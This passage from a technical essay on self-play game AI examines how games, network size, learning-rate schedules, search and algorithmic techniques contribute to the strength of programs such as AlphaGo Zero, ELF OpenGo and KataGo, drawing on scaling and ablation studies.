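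How often the network agrees with human players is an even poorer guide to how much further games will help. Its rate of matching professional moves levelled off at about 46% after 125,000 batches, roughly 8% of the run, but its strength kept rising for most of the remainder.

Some of ELF OpenGo's skills also improved much more slowly than its overall strength. Human beginners learn ladders, which can run across the whole board, from a few examples. Tian and colleagues collected 100 positions involving ladders, and ELF OpenGo still made mistakes in them late in training. Searching with 6,400 simulations instead of 1,600 reduced the mistakes but did not eliminate them. Tian and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, memorise particular ladders instead of learning the general pattern.

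The ladder results also depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each batch moves the network's weights. Lowering a high rate lets the weights settle instead of shifting from batch to batch, which can make a network stronger quickly, with few new games. Teams usually lower the rate late in a run, so on a chart of strength against games, the resulting improvement looks like a benefit of playing more.

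In ELF OpenGo, the learning rate was 0.01 for the first 500,000 batches, 0.001 for the next 500,000 and 0.0001 for the last. The network matched the prototype's strength around the second reduction, so the result cannot be attributed to 13 million games alone. Ladder play, by contrast, improved while the learning rate was constant, worsened after a reduction and then recovered.

Other runs have the same problem. AlphaGo Zero's schedule lowered the learning rate after 400,000 and 600,000 batches. If the first run trained at a steady pace, the reductions came after about 41 and 62 hours, and the last 43% of its games were played after the first reduction. It overtook AlphaGo Lee at 36 hours, before either reduction. Wu cut KataGo's learning rate tenfold after 17.5 of the 19 days to maximise its final strength, with only about 5% of the games left to play.

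The second AlphaGo Zero run provides cleaner evidence because its network stayed the same size throughout and, under the published schedule, its learning rate stayed at 0.0001 for the last 2.5 million of its 3.1 million batches. Its rating kept rising slowly over that period, so more games and updates helped a 40-block network without a further change in learning rate. How much of the gain came from the games and how much from the updates is still unknown.

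Tian and colleagues continued ELF OpenGo to 2 million batches at a lower learning rate of 0.00001, but improvement was minimal and training was unstable. The network may have reached its limit, or the games may have become too similar because nearly identical networks were producing them. Tian and colleagues also judged from the win rates that half as many batches at each of the three earlier learning rates could have given similar strength. If so, about 10 million games might have been enough, but they did not test this.

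A team could separate the two effects by saving the network at two points in a run, training each copy for the same number of batches at a lower learning rate, and comparing the results. Both copies would then have had equal time to settle, although the later one would still have had more updates in total.

### KataGo's growth since 2019

KataGo's 2019 run changed the network as well as the learning rate. Wu began with a small network and switched to larger ones as they caught up. The table gives the strongest network of each size, with ratings relative to ELF OpenGo at the same search limit:

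| Network | Games so far | Elo relative to ELF OpenGo | Gain per doubling of games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 blocks, 96 filters | 0.4 million | −1,276 | – |
| 10 blocks, 128 filters | 1.0 million | −850 | 322 |
| 15 blocks, 192 filters | 2.5 million | −329 | 394 |
| 20 blocks, 256 filters | 4.2 million | +76 | 541 |

Each doubling added more than the one before, although gains from games alone would be expected to shrink as the program approached its limit. The larger networks are a likely reason, and KataGo's deeper searches after the first two days and the final cut in the learning rate probably helped too.

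Since November 2020, volunteers have been generating games for KataGo's public run, which continues from the end of an earlier one. The counter on KataGo's training site showed 59.7 million games in April 2024. The total was 92.8 million in April 2026 and 106.3 million by that autumn, about 25 times as many as in the 2019 run. Contributors were then adding about 408,000 games a week, enough to match the 4.9 million games of AlphaGo Zero's first run in 12 weeks.

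KataGo's growing collection of games only partly explains its continued improvement. In January 2023, the developers released a new 18-block design that was about as strong as their 60-block networks but faster. In March 2026, an outside contributor released a network trained mostly on the project's public data with a new optimizer, the rule that converts errors into changes to the weights. By early April it was the strongest network with a reliable rating, ahead of the run's own latest network, whose name indicates the same number of blocks and filters. This comparison comes close to testing an algorithmic change on fixed data, but the training data were not entirely the same and the learning rates may have differed.

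In August 2026, the project began switching self-play to Transformers, and a Transformer soon became its strongest network. The developers reported in September that training problems were probably making these networks weaker than they should be, so further gains may come from fixing the training as well as from new games.

The project's ratings also favor slower networks, because both networks in a rating game use the same number of simulations, which gives the slower one more computing time. The developers estimate that doubling a network's speed is worth about 150 to 250 Elo points. A network that takes twice as long per evaluation could therefore lead by 200 points on the chart and have no advantage at equal time. KataGo's networks are also rated only against one another, which may inflate their ratings slightly.

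### Weaknesses that more games did not remove

A program learns little from ordinary self-play about positions that its games rarely reach. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes one such gap, a Go problem that modern programs all failed. KataGo's developer responded by training the program for a week on that problem alone, starting from a network about as strong as ELF OpenGo.

Opponents can also exploit such gaps. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary program to beat one fixed version of KataGo. That version had trained for more than 15,000 GPU-days, about 30 times what KataGo had needed to surpass ELF OpenGo. The adversary won more than 97% of its games when KataGo searched enough to be superhuman, and 72% when KataGo used 10 million simulations per move. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the compute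 used to train KataGo.

The adversary beat KataGo by leading it to misjudge large groups of stones in a specific way, not by playing Go well, since it loses to human amateurs. Wang and colleagues found that the same strategy worked against other superhuman Go programs and that human experts could learn it. A program's Elo rating does not reflect such a weakness if its usual opponents never exploit it.

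Further training helped when it included the right positions. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of self-play games from positions that exposed the weakness, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The resulting networks defended well against the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested whether the defence would hold against adversaries that had trained against the improved networks:

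| KataGo network | Simulations per move | Win rate of an adversary trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

The May 2023 result comes from Wang and colleagues. The adversaries and the amount of search differ between rows, so the rows do not form a trend, but they do show that the defence made KataGo harder to beat while leaving it vulnerable. Another adversary found a different kind of mistake and won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 simulations, though it did less well against deeper searches.

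Tseng and colleagues also tried a more thorough defence. Over nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. In each round of defence, 18% of KataGo's games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play. The final network usually lost only a few percent of its games against the earlier adversaries. The last adversary still won 42% of its games against it at 65,536 simulations per move, and a separately trained adversary, which used less than 5% of the defender's training compute, won 81% at 512 simulations. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the original one and look much alike to a human player, but KataGo's defence against one version carried over poorly to the next.

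To test whether the convolutional network caused the weakness, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program to professional strength with a Transformer instead, and the same kind of attack beat it too. KataGo's recent move to Transformers is therefore unlikely to remove the weakness by itself. Tseng and colleagues now consider self-play a likely cause, since a program that plays only against an equally strong copy of itself may never explore the positions it misjudges. They reached this explanation by elimination and did not test it directly, which could be done by training a program from the start against more varied opponents.

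## Scaling experiments on games, network size and compute

A run like AlphaGo Zero's takes too much compute to repeat for many combinations of network size and number of games. In a small game, an AlphaZero run can take only a few hours on one graphics card, so researchers can keep the algorithm fixed, vary the resources and compare hundreds of trained players. Some small games also have exact solvers, which researchers can use to measure how far a program is from perfect play.

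### Hex on boards of different sizes

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones chose the game because its rules stay the same on a board of any size. He trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, varying the network's depth (up to 8 layers), its width (up to 1,024 neurons per layer) and how long it trained. The search always visited 64 nodes per move in training. He saved each model at several points in training, which gave him 2,800 players, and rated them from 1,024 games for each pairing. Training took about 500 GPU-hours in total. Jones set the rating of MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on these boards, to zero, so a rating of −500 means 500 Elo points below perfect play.

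For each board he then took the highest rating that any model reached at each level of compute. This frontier is flat at the level of random play, rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and flattens again at perfect play. On the rising part, his fit is

Elo = 510 × log₁₀ C − 430 × b − 4,400

where C is training compute in FLOP and b is the number of rows on the board. (In the text he rounds the slope to 500.) Setting the rating to zero gives the compute needed for perfect play. For a 9 × 9 board, log₁₀ C is (430 × 9 + 4,400)/510, or 16.2, which is about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Each additional row multiplies the requirement by 10^(430/510), or about 7.

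The formula assumes the same slope on every board. Jones checked this by fitting it to the smaller boards only and predicting the frontiers of the larger ones. The predictions were accurate, and their error shrank quickly as he added boards to the fit. He also looked for sudden jumps in strength, which might have indicated that a model had learned some key idea, and found none.

The slope measures the gain from more compute when network size and training length are both chosen well. Because the models on the frontier differ in both, the slope doesn't measure how much the same network would gain from playing ten times as many games.

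### Bradley–Terry strength and diminishing returns

Whether returns to compute diminish depends on the measure of strength. A straight line in Elo, with a gain of b points per tenfold compute, is a power law in Bradley–Terry strength with exponent b/400. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, calculate an exponent of about 1.3 for Jones's Hex models. For their own models, which played Connect Four and Pentago, the exponent was 0.55, or 220 Elo points per tenfold compute. The table shows what these slopes imply if they hold over a thousandfold increase, with 500 as the slope for Hex:

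| Compute | Hex: Elo gain | Hex: strength | Hex: score against the starting version | Connect Four: Elo gain | Connect Four: strength | Connect Four: score against the starting version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 500 | 18 | 94.7% | 220 | 3.5 | 78% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 316 | 99.7% | 440 | 13 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 1,500 | 5,623 | 99.98% | 660 | 45 | 98% |

Both games show diminishing returns in Elo, since each further gain of the same size takes ten times as much compute as the last. In Bradley–Terry strength, returns also diminish in Connect Four but increase in Hex, where 100 times the compute gives 316 times the strength. The score against the starting version in Hex hardly changes after the first tenfold increase in compute, although each later version would still beat the one before it just as decisively.

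*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result. If two developers' compute grows exponentially at different rates, their results on any bounded measure eventually converge, but on many unbounded measures they do not. For example, if one team's compute quadruples each year while another's doubles, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 500 Elo points, the first team's lead grows by 150 points a year. Both teams' scores against a human champion still approach 100%, so someone who tests a Go program only against humans could wrongly conclude that more self-play has stopped helping.

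An exponent of 1 has a simple interpretation, which Jones credits to Paul Christiano. Suppose each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the player with the highest number wins. If one player draws n numbers and the other m, each of the n + m numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins with probability n/(n + m). The odds are n to m, so Bradley–Terry strength equals compute. A player with twice the compute wins two-thirds of the games, and ten times the compute adds exactly 400 Elo points. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) prove that this 400-point gain holds for any continuous distribution of scores, and they use it as a baseline for language-model agents that make repeated attempts at a task.

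Jones's Hex models won about two-thirds of their games against opponents with half the compute, and he suggested that each model might have a pool of strategies proportional to its compute. He said the match could be a coincidence, and later results make that more likely. His explanation predicts a slope of 400 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute. His fitted slope is 510, which is a difference of 330 points over a thousandfold increase, and the slope in Connect Four and Pentago is only about half the predicted value.

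### The ceiling of perfect play

Once a program plays almost perfectly, extra games, larger networks and better algorithms all appear to add no strength. In Jones's fit, a program that just reaches perfect play on a 9 × 9 board gains nothing from ten times as much compute. If the fit also holds for a 10 × 10 board, the original compute leaves a program 430 points short of perfect play there, and the tenfold increase closes that gap. Researchers comparing programs therefore need a game hard enough that the programs don't already play it almost perfectly.

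Neumann and Gros used solvers to estimate the Elo rating of perfect play. In Connect Four, the straight line no longer held for agents within about 10 Elo points of a perfect solver, so they left those agents out of the fit. For Pentago, they built a nearly perfect opponent by giving their best agent ten times the usual search and a 4-terabyte database of optimal moves for the first part of the game. No such solver exists for Go on the full board, so when a Go program's curve flattens, it is hard to tell whether the program is approaching perfect play or has reached a limit of its network or training method.

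### Exchanging training compute for search

Jones also varied the number of search nodes that trained 9 × 9 models used during play, from 1 to 512. For every tenfold increase in training compute, a model needed about one-fifteenth as much test-time compute to reach the same rating, until the search was down to a single node. Doubling training compute therefore cuts the test-time compute needed by a factor of about 2.3 (15^0.3).

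Suppose a program took 10¹⁵ FLOP to train and needs 3 × 10⁹ FLOP per move to reach a desired rating. With ten times the training, it would need only 2 × 10⁸ FLOP per move. The additional training takes 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP and saves 2.8 × 10⁹ FLOP per move, so it reduces total compute after about 3.2 million moves. It would use far more compute than it saves in a single match, but would save compute overall for a program that thousands of people use every day.

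Jones had expected a given improvement in play to require far less test-time compute than training compute. His explanation for the nearly even trade-off between the two is that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

The exchange rate also implies a value for search. If ten times the training and 15 times the search both add 500 points, then ten times the search adds 500/log₁₀ 15, or about 425. A chess experiment suggests that this rate holds only over a limited range. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained an AlphaZero-type program for 2.5 days on eight consumer GPUs and rated it against the chess engine Stockfish 13:

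| Searches per move | Elo rating | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The gain from 100 to 1,000 searches is close to the Hex figure, but the next two gains are less than half as large. The two deepest searches explored several lines in parallel, which weakens play a little. At 1,000 searches, exploring 16 lines at once weakened Braun's program by about 45 points. The loss should be smaller in deeper searches, so parallel search explains only a small part of the drop in gains.

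Search could not make up for a much smaller network either. Braun trained a network with 13.4 times fewer parameters (adjustable weights) on 20 million stored positions from the main program's self-play. With 100,000 searches per move, the smaller network was rated 2,873, no higher than the full network with 1,000. Training on a fixed set of positions rather than its own games may have held it back. Better networks can also make search more valuable. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), AlphaGo-type programs gained more strength from extra thinking time than conventional engines did.

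### Network size in Connect Four and Pentago

Neumann and Gros wanted to separate the effect of network size from that of total compute. In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four. In Pentago, they try to line up five marbles and rotate a quarter of the board after every move. A Connect Four player has at most 7 options and a Pentago player up to 288. The networks were simple ones with fully connected layers between 4 and 256 neurons wide, and every search ran 300 simulations per move. Neumann and Gros trained each configuration six times from different random starting weights and found these exponents:

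| Relation | Connect Four | Pentago |
|---|---|---|
| Strength and network size, with ample training | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Strength and training compute, at the best network size | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Best network size and training compute | 0.62 | 0.63 |

With ample training, a network with ten times as many parameters is about 350 Elo points stronger. All the networks in this comparison trained for 10,000 steps, and each step required the same number of new positions, so the larger networks did not learn from more data. They used more compute, though, because each evaluation required more computation.

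The third exponent follows from the other two. With ample training, strength grows as N^0.88, where N is the number of parameters. At the best size for each budget, it grows as C^0.55. If the best-sized network always reaches about the same fraction of the strength it would have after ample training, the two expressions must grow together:

N^0.88 ∝ C^0.55, so N ∝ C^(0.55/0.88) = C^0.62

The best network sizes in the experiments followed this rule closely. With ten times the compute, the best network is 10^0.62, or 4.2, times as large. If the compute per evaluation is proportional to the number of parameters, the number of positions grows by the remaining factor of 10/4.2, or 2.4. A team with more compute should thus increase both network size and self-play volume, but network size faster. It should also stop training well before the network stops improving, because the compute needed to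 reach that point would produce a stronger player if used to train a larger network.

Larger networks also learned more from the same number of self-play positions. This interaction between network size and self-play data could not be inferred from AlphaGo Zero's two runs.

Neumann and Gros indirectly measured how the benefit of longer training depends on network size by comparing networks of different sizes at several stages of training. Larger networks were stronger early on, and their advantage grew with training until it approached a limit. In a made-up example, a tenfold larger network leads by 200 points after a short run and by 350 after a long one. The longer run adds 150 points more to the large network than to the small one, which in a factorial experiment is a positive interaction between network size and training length. An experimenter who tested more games only on the small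 network would underestimate their value for the large one.

A longer run also includes more network updates, so the additional games alone would not account for the 150 points. Time limits during play can also reduce the advantage of larger networks. When Neumann and Gros gave their Connect Four agents equal compute per move, small networks could run up to a hundred times as many simulations as the largest. Strength still increased with size at first, but the largest networks fell below the trend. With more compute per move, this drop began at larger network sizes.

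### Rare positions and networks that play worse

In a later paper, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros tried to explain these regularities by how often different positions occur during self-play. In Connect Four and Pentago, the frequency of the nth most common position was roughly proportional to 1/n, a pattern called Zipf's law that linguists know from word frequencies.

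The pattern arises largely because the game branches. If every position offers seven equally likely moves, the starting position occurs in every game, each of the seven positions after one move occurs in a seventh of the games, and each of the 49 positions after two moves occurs in a forty-ninth. A position's frequency is therefore roughly inversely proportional to its rank. Even random players produced a similar pattern.

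The networks' value estimates were most accurate for the most frequent positions and got steadily worse for rarer ones. This is surprising because the frequent positions come early in the game and take a solver the longest to evaluate. If a program learns positions in order of frequency, Zipf's law may explain why Elo rises with the logarithm of resources. Positions ranked 101 to 1,000 together come up about as often as those ranked 11 to 100, but each is a tenth as frequent, so the program needs ten times as many games to see it as often. Each tenfold increase in games would then raise Elo by a roughly constant amount. This link between frequency and Elo is speculative, and Neumann and Gros say no complete model of it exists yet.

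They also found that in checkers and Oware, an African game of capturing seeds, ratings rose with network size up to a point and then fell. In Oware, agents trained with other settings reached higher ratings, so the ceiling of perfect play does not explain the decline there.

Both games remove pieces from the board, so many different matches end in the same few nearly empty positions. In Oware, the 100 or so most frequent positions were all openings, but beyond about rank 160, more than 80% were endings. The largest networks predicted the results of these endings better than smaller networks but were worse at judging openings. Openings matter more for strength because a short search can usually solve an ending without help from the network.

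Neumann and Gros suggest that the large networks forgot the openings. The largest Oware network evaluated openings better at first and then worse, while its evaluation of endings kept improving. As players get stronger, the usual result from an opening position changes and the network has to relearn it, whereas the result of a late ending hardly changes. A large network that has memorised many endings might retain them and lose some of its ability to relearn openings. A smaller network wouldn't have the capacity to memorise so many endings.

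The explanation fits the Oware measurements, but Neumann and Gros did not confirm it with an experiment. Removing all late positions from training does not solve the problem. Their analysis leaves out positions that appeared only once, which make up most of the training data. The evidence from checkers is also weaker. They do not expect Go or chess to have the same pattern of endings, because a Go board is usually full at the end and checkmate can occur with many pieces left. Their results therefore give little reason to expect larger networks to play worse in those two games.

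### Predicting larger runs

A formula that fits finished runs may still fail to predict larger ones. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, though not with self-play. Their agents played two single-player video games, Starpilot and Craftax, without using search. Since the agents had no opponents, Zheng and colleagues calculated Elo ratings by comparing every pair of agents on the same set of test levels and counting the higher reward on each level as a win.

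In runs of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP, Elo rose by a steady 241 points per tenfold increase in compute in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. Extrapolating these trends to 10¹⁸ FLOP gave predictions that were off by 41 and 45 points, in opposite directions. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the predictions were about 80 points too high in both games. The trends were still useful for prediction over these two further orders of magnitude, but progress may have been starting to slow. Average reward was much harder to extrapolate than Elo.

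In these games, experience should grow faster than network size as compute increases, the reverse of Neumann and Gros's result for Connect Four. The best network size, measured in compute per video frame, grew as total compute to the power of about 0.44. With ten times the compute, the best network therefore used 2.7 times as much compute per frame and trained on 3.7 times as many frames.

Training settings could account for part of the difference. Zheng and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and the batch size (the number of observations behind each update) to the compute budget, and the best batch size grew three- to sixfold for every hundredfold increase in compute. Neumann and Gros used the same default settings for nearly all their runs. They warn that tuning could change their exponents, as it did for language models when later researchers corrected the first published scaling laws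 by adjusting the learning-rate schedule.

The trend also reversed temporarily in Craftax. A larger network did better than a smaller one at 10¹⁴ FLOP, worse at 3 × 10¹⁴ and better again at 10¹⁵, so comparing the two only at 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP would have been misleading about the overall trend. During the reversal, the agents were learning to enter a dungeon and stopped fighting the enemies outside it. Zheng and colleagues suspect that this switch between skills required little extra capacity, so the smaller network benefited from seeing more frames for the same compute. They doubt that one scaling law can cover all of reinforcement learning.

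### From small games to Go and chess

Elo probably also rises with the logarithm of compute in Go and chess. Fogelson and colleagues cite a study of historical programs in both games that found this pattern, although the programs' algorithms changed too. The slope does not transfer between games, however. It was more than twice as steep in Hex as in Connect Four and Pentago. Neumann and Gros could not explain why, but they point out that the games differ and that Jones varied network depth while they varied only width. Using the Hex slope to convert a Go program's Elo gain into a compute multiplier could therefore be very misleading.

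Long extrapolations in board size are also sensitive to small errors in the growth rate. Extending Jones's formula to a 19 × 19 board gives about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for perfect play in Hex, roughly 180 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero's first run. This estimate assumes that each added row multiplies the compute required by 7, including ten rows beyond the data. If the factor for those ten rows were 6, the estimate would be about a fifth as large, and if it were 8, nearly four times as large.

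Neumann and Gros cautiously extrapolated that, if their rule for the best network size applied to Go, chess and shogi, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero should have used networks up to 100 times larger. The long, nearly flat ends of both programs' learning curves would fit this, since a network that is too small for its compute budget improves very slowly for much of its training.

However, counting parameters exaggerates the mismatch. AlphaGo Zero's convolutional network uses nearly every weight 361 times per evaluation, once for each point on the board, while a fully connected network like those of Neumann and Gros uses each weight once. For the same number of parameters, the Go network therefore needs about 361 times as much computation per evaluation. This difference alone could account for a 100-fold gap if computation per evaluation matters more than the number of parameters.

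Comparing AlphaGo Zero's two runs avoids that problem because both used the same type of network. The second run used twelve times as much self-play compute, and under the small-game rule the best use of it would have been a network 12^0.62, or 4.7, times as large and 2.6 times as many positions. DeepMind instead doubled the network and played 5.9 times as many games, which by that rule put too much of the additional compute into games. With the exponent from Craftax and Starpilot, the network would be about 3 times as large, with about 4 times as many positions. Both calculations give a larger network than DeepMind chose, but neither includes the time limit in a match, which favours smaller networks.

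Braun's chess project is a more direct check at moderate scale, with mixed results. Braun considered tuning the program on 7 × 7 and 9 × 9 Go to save compute but decided against it because the best settings seemed unlikely to suit chess. On those boards, the first player had a strong advantage, games were short, and the network quickly learned to predict the winner. KataGo's mixture of deep and brief searches did not help in chess either. Braun attributes this to chess games being shorter, so that finished games take less compute and the program gains less from playing more of them at the expense of search targets.

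The final chess network had 6.3 million parameters and learned from 3.25 million games. Braun then continued training with a deeper and wider network, which matched the smaller one but did not clearly surpass it. This does not refute the Connect Four result, because the larger network started as a copy of the smaller one's behaviour and trained for only a limited time. Braun suggests possible causes for the plateau, including too little search in self-play, too much reuse of old positions and a network that was still too small. Braun recommends testing each at equal compute.

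## Ablation experiments on algorithms and architecture

Ablation experiments vary the algorithm and keep the resources fixed, the reverse of scaling experiments. This makes them the most direct way to measure what an algorithm contributes. They use short runs, small boards or a fixed set of games to reduce the compute needed.

### AlphaGo Zero's four networks

Silver and colleagues at DeepMind compared four networks in a two-by-two factorial experiment, using either plain layers (as in AlphaGo Lee) or residual ones (as in AlphaGo Zero), and either separate or joint policy and value networks. They trained all four on the same games with the same loss, gave each AlphaGo Zero's search, and had the resulting programs play one another at five seconds per move. Residual layers added over 600 Elo points, and joining the two networks added about 600 more. These rounded figures are too coarse to calculate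 the interaction between the two changes.

The gain from using a residual network is partly a gain from compute. In a residual network, shortcuts carry each block's input past its layers, so the block only has to learn a correction, which makes very deep networks easier to train. AlphaGo Zero's network had 39 layers and AlphaGo Lee's had 12, counting the first convolution in both and excluding AlphaGo Zero's output layers. If the plain networks in the test kept AlphaGo Lee's depth, each evaluation by a residual network took about three times as much computation. The time limit already accounted for this in play, because the deeper network could run fewer simulations in five seconds, but that network had still received more compute in training.

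Joining the networks slightly lowered the accuracy of move predictions but improved predictions of the winner. Silver and colleagues attribute the 600-point Elo gain partly to speed but mainly to regularisation, because the shared layers have to serve two purposes and so have less room to memorise. A rough calculation supports the view that speed was the smaller factor. Two separate networks need about twice as much computation per position as one joint network. KataGo's developers estimate that doubling speed adds 150 to 250 Elo points, so speed would explain between a quarter and two-fifths of the gain if their estimate also holds for AlphaGo Zero.

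The training games came from a system that used the best-performing design, a joint residual network. This could have favoured that design, since a network of the same type may reproduce the search results in those games more easily. It could also have narrowed the gap, because the older designs learned from stronger games than they could have generated themselves. Repeating the test with games from a program with separate convolutional networks would show which effect is larger.

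The two gains add up to more than the 1,119-point gap between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master. The figures differ because they come from different tournaments and because the old architecture ran under different conditions in each. AlphaGo Lee had 48 TPUs and used rollouts, which could correct a poor value network. In the four-network test, the old architecture ran with AlphaGo Zero's search, which has no rollouts. Removing rollouts had lowered the 2016 program's rating by 713 points, so a weak value network probably did more damage in the test than in AlphaGo Lee.

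Elo gains can be added together only if each change is made to a program that already contains the earlier ones and all the ratings come from one pool of players. The architecture test started from a program that was never a version of AlphaGo, so its 1,200 points cannot be counted as part of the gain from AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Master.

### How KataGo's techniques work

David Wu's ablations of KataGo tested six techniques and covered more of the training method than the four-network test. Each reduced version generated its own games, so the measured drops in performance include the effect of worse training data, which that test left out.

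Playout cap randomization eases the conflict between the value output, which needs many games, and the policy output, which needs deep searches. On a random quarter of the moves, KataGo searched until its tree had 600 positions, and on the others it stopped at 100. (After two days, the limits rose to 1,000 and 200.) It recorded only the deeply searched moves for training. The average search was

0.25 × 600 + 0.75 × 100 = 225 positions.

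For the same compute, KataGo could play about 2.7 times as many games, and therefore get 2.7 times as many game results, as it could by searching 600 positions on every move. It still got two-thirds as many policy targets.

Forced playouts make the search give unusual moves a fair trial. The noise that KataGo, like AlphaGo Zero, adds at the root is not always enough, because a good move can look bad at first, and the search then abandons it. KataGo therefore guarantees every root move that has received a simulation at least

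√(2 × P × N)

simulations, where P is the move's probability including noise and N is the number of simulations so far. A move with a probability of 1% gets at least three or four out of 600.

Most moves that receive forced visits are bad, and the network would learn to play them if those visits stayed in the training target. Policy target pruning removes the forced visits unless the move turned out well enough that the search would have made them anyway. It also removes any move left with a single visit. The search can then explore widely without training the network to play the bad moves it tries.

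Global pooling gives the network information about the whole board. A convolutional layer with 3 × 3 filters passes information only one point. KataGo's smallest network had twelve such layers and a first layer with 5 × 5 filters, for a reach of 14 points, while opposite edges of the board are 18 points apart. Pooling layers compute the average and the maximum of a filter's output over all points and feed both back to every point. This helps in a ko, a fight over repeated captures in which players have to make threats elsewhere on the board. It also helps with local decisions that depend on a player's overall lead, since the leader usually prefers simple positions.

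The last three techniques add information to the training targets or the inputs:

- With the auxiliary policy target, the network also predicts the search probabilities for the opponent's next move. KataGo never uses this prediction in play. It serves only to make each position more informative, and it costs almost nothing.
- With the ownership and score targets, the network predicts which player will own each point at the end of the game, and by how much the winner will win. Suppose Black loses because a group in one corner dies. The result alone tells the network that its evaluation was wrong, while the ownership target shows that the error was in the corner.
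- Game-specific inputs tell the network how many liberties (adjacent empty points) a group has, whether a ladder would capture it and which areas are unconditionally safe. Wu tested them together with two small rule changes that shorten the end of the game.

Wu concludes from the ownership targets that whenever a result is the sum of smaller events, predicting those events should help a network learn. None of the six techniques uses recorded human games, although the game-specific inputs encode human knowledge of Go.

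### KataGo's compute multipliers

Wu trained a version of KataGo without each technique for about two days and rated all versions after the same amount of self-play compute:

| Removed technique | Applies to | Elo rating | Loss | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1,329 | – | 1.00 |
| Playout cap randomization | Many games | 1,242 | 87 | 1.37 |
| Forced playouts and target pruning | Many games | 1,276 | 53 | 1.25 |
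| Global pooling | Many games | 1,153 | 176 | 1.60 |
| Auxiliary policy target | Many games | 1,255 | 74 | 1.30 |
| Ownership and score targets | Go | 1,139 | 190 | 1.65 |
| Game-specific inputs and rule changes | Go | 1,168 | 161 | 1.55 |

Each multiplier is the compute a reduced version of KataGo used to reach its final rating, divided by the compute the full version needed to reach that same rating. Without ownership and score targets, KataGo reached 1,139 points by the end of the test. The full version reached that rating with 61% of the compute, which gives a multiplier of 1.65.

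A comparison at the full version's final rating could give a different multiplier. The full version gained 190 points while its compute grew by a factor of 1.65, or about 870 points per tenfold increase in compute. Over the last 1.25-fold increase, the rate was about 550. If the version without ownership and score targets also improved at 550 points per tenfold increase, it would need 10^(190/550), or about 2.2, times as much compute to reach 1,329.

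The product of the six multipliers is 9.1. The four general techniques contribute a factor of 3.6 and the two Go-specific ones a factor of 2.6. This classification is debatable, because other games also have results that consist of smaller parts. If the ownership and score targets count as general, the split becomes 5.9 and 1.55. A general technique also doesn't necessarily help in every game. For example, Braun found no gain from playout cap randomization in chess.

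Multiplying the factors assumes that each technique saves the same proportion of compute whether or not the others are present. Wu did not test this assumption by training a version with all six removed. In Gundlach and colleagues' language-model experiment, multiplying factors in this way overstated the combined effect.

Multiplying the gains from KataGo's individual ablations could underestimate or overestimate the total gain. Playout cap randomization supplies more game results, and the ownership and score targets extract more information from each result, so each may partly compensate when the other is removed, which would make the product too low. If two techniques work only as a pair and together halve the compute required, each ablation gives a multiplier of 2, and the product of 4 counts the same gain twice. Removing each pair of techniques in turn would take 15 more runs and show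 how any two interact. Testing all combinations of the six techniques would take 64 runs.

The multipliers also depend on settings that Wu lacked the resources to tune. He mostly guessed the weights for the auxiliary targets, and he kept the settings the same in the reduced versions, except for a larger training window in one version with deep searches. Better weights might have made the auxiliary targets look more valuable, but a version without them might have made up some of the difference with a different learning rate or a different weight on the game result.

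The two-day test may also have been too short to show the full effect of some techniques. Removing global pooling, forced playouts or the auxiliary policy target made little difference early in training and more later on. Wu suspects that their value kept growing after the test ended, and that the product of 9.1 therefore underestimates the speedup in his 19-day run. The delay also suggests that pooling's main benefit is not in carrying information across the board. Pooling helped little in the early networks, which were the smallest and had the shortest reach, and more in the later ones, which had enough layers to carry information across the board without it.

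Wu estimates that KataGo needed about a fiftieth of ELF OpenGo's self-play compute. That saving is more than five times the product of the six multipliers, so even a somewhat larger product would leave part of it unexplained. Wu attributes some of the difference to infrastructure and implementation.

### Learning from shallow searches

KataGo saves compute by searching deeply on only some of its moves. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) instead redesigns AlphaZero's search so that a program can learn even if every search is shallow.

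A search with few simulations can produce worse moves than the network that guides it. Suppose a position has three moves with true values of 0, 0 and 1, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Sampling moves from these probabilities yields 0.2 on average. A search that examines only the two most probable moves misses the third and yields 0. Training on the search result then makes the network worse. A full-size Go board has up to 362 possible moves, including the pass, so a search with few simulations must skip nearly all of them.

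The remedy is to choose the candidates at random in a particular way. For each move *a*, the program draws a random number g(a) from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a long right tail, and adds it to the logarithm of the move's probability. The move with the highest sum is then an ordinary random draw from the network's probabilities, and the n highest sums give n different candidates. After searching them, the program picks the candidate with the highest

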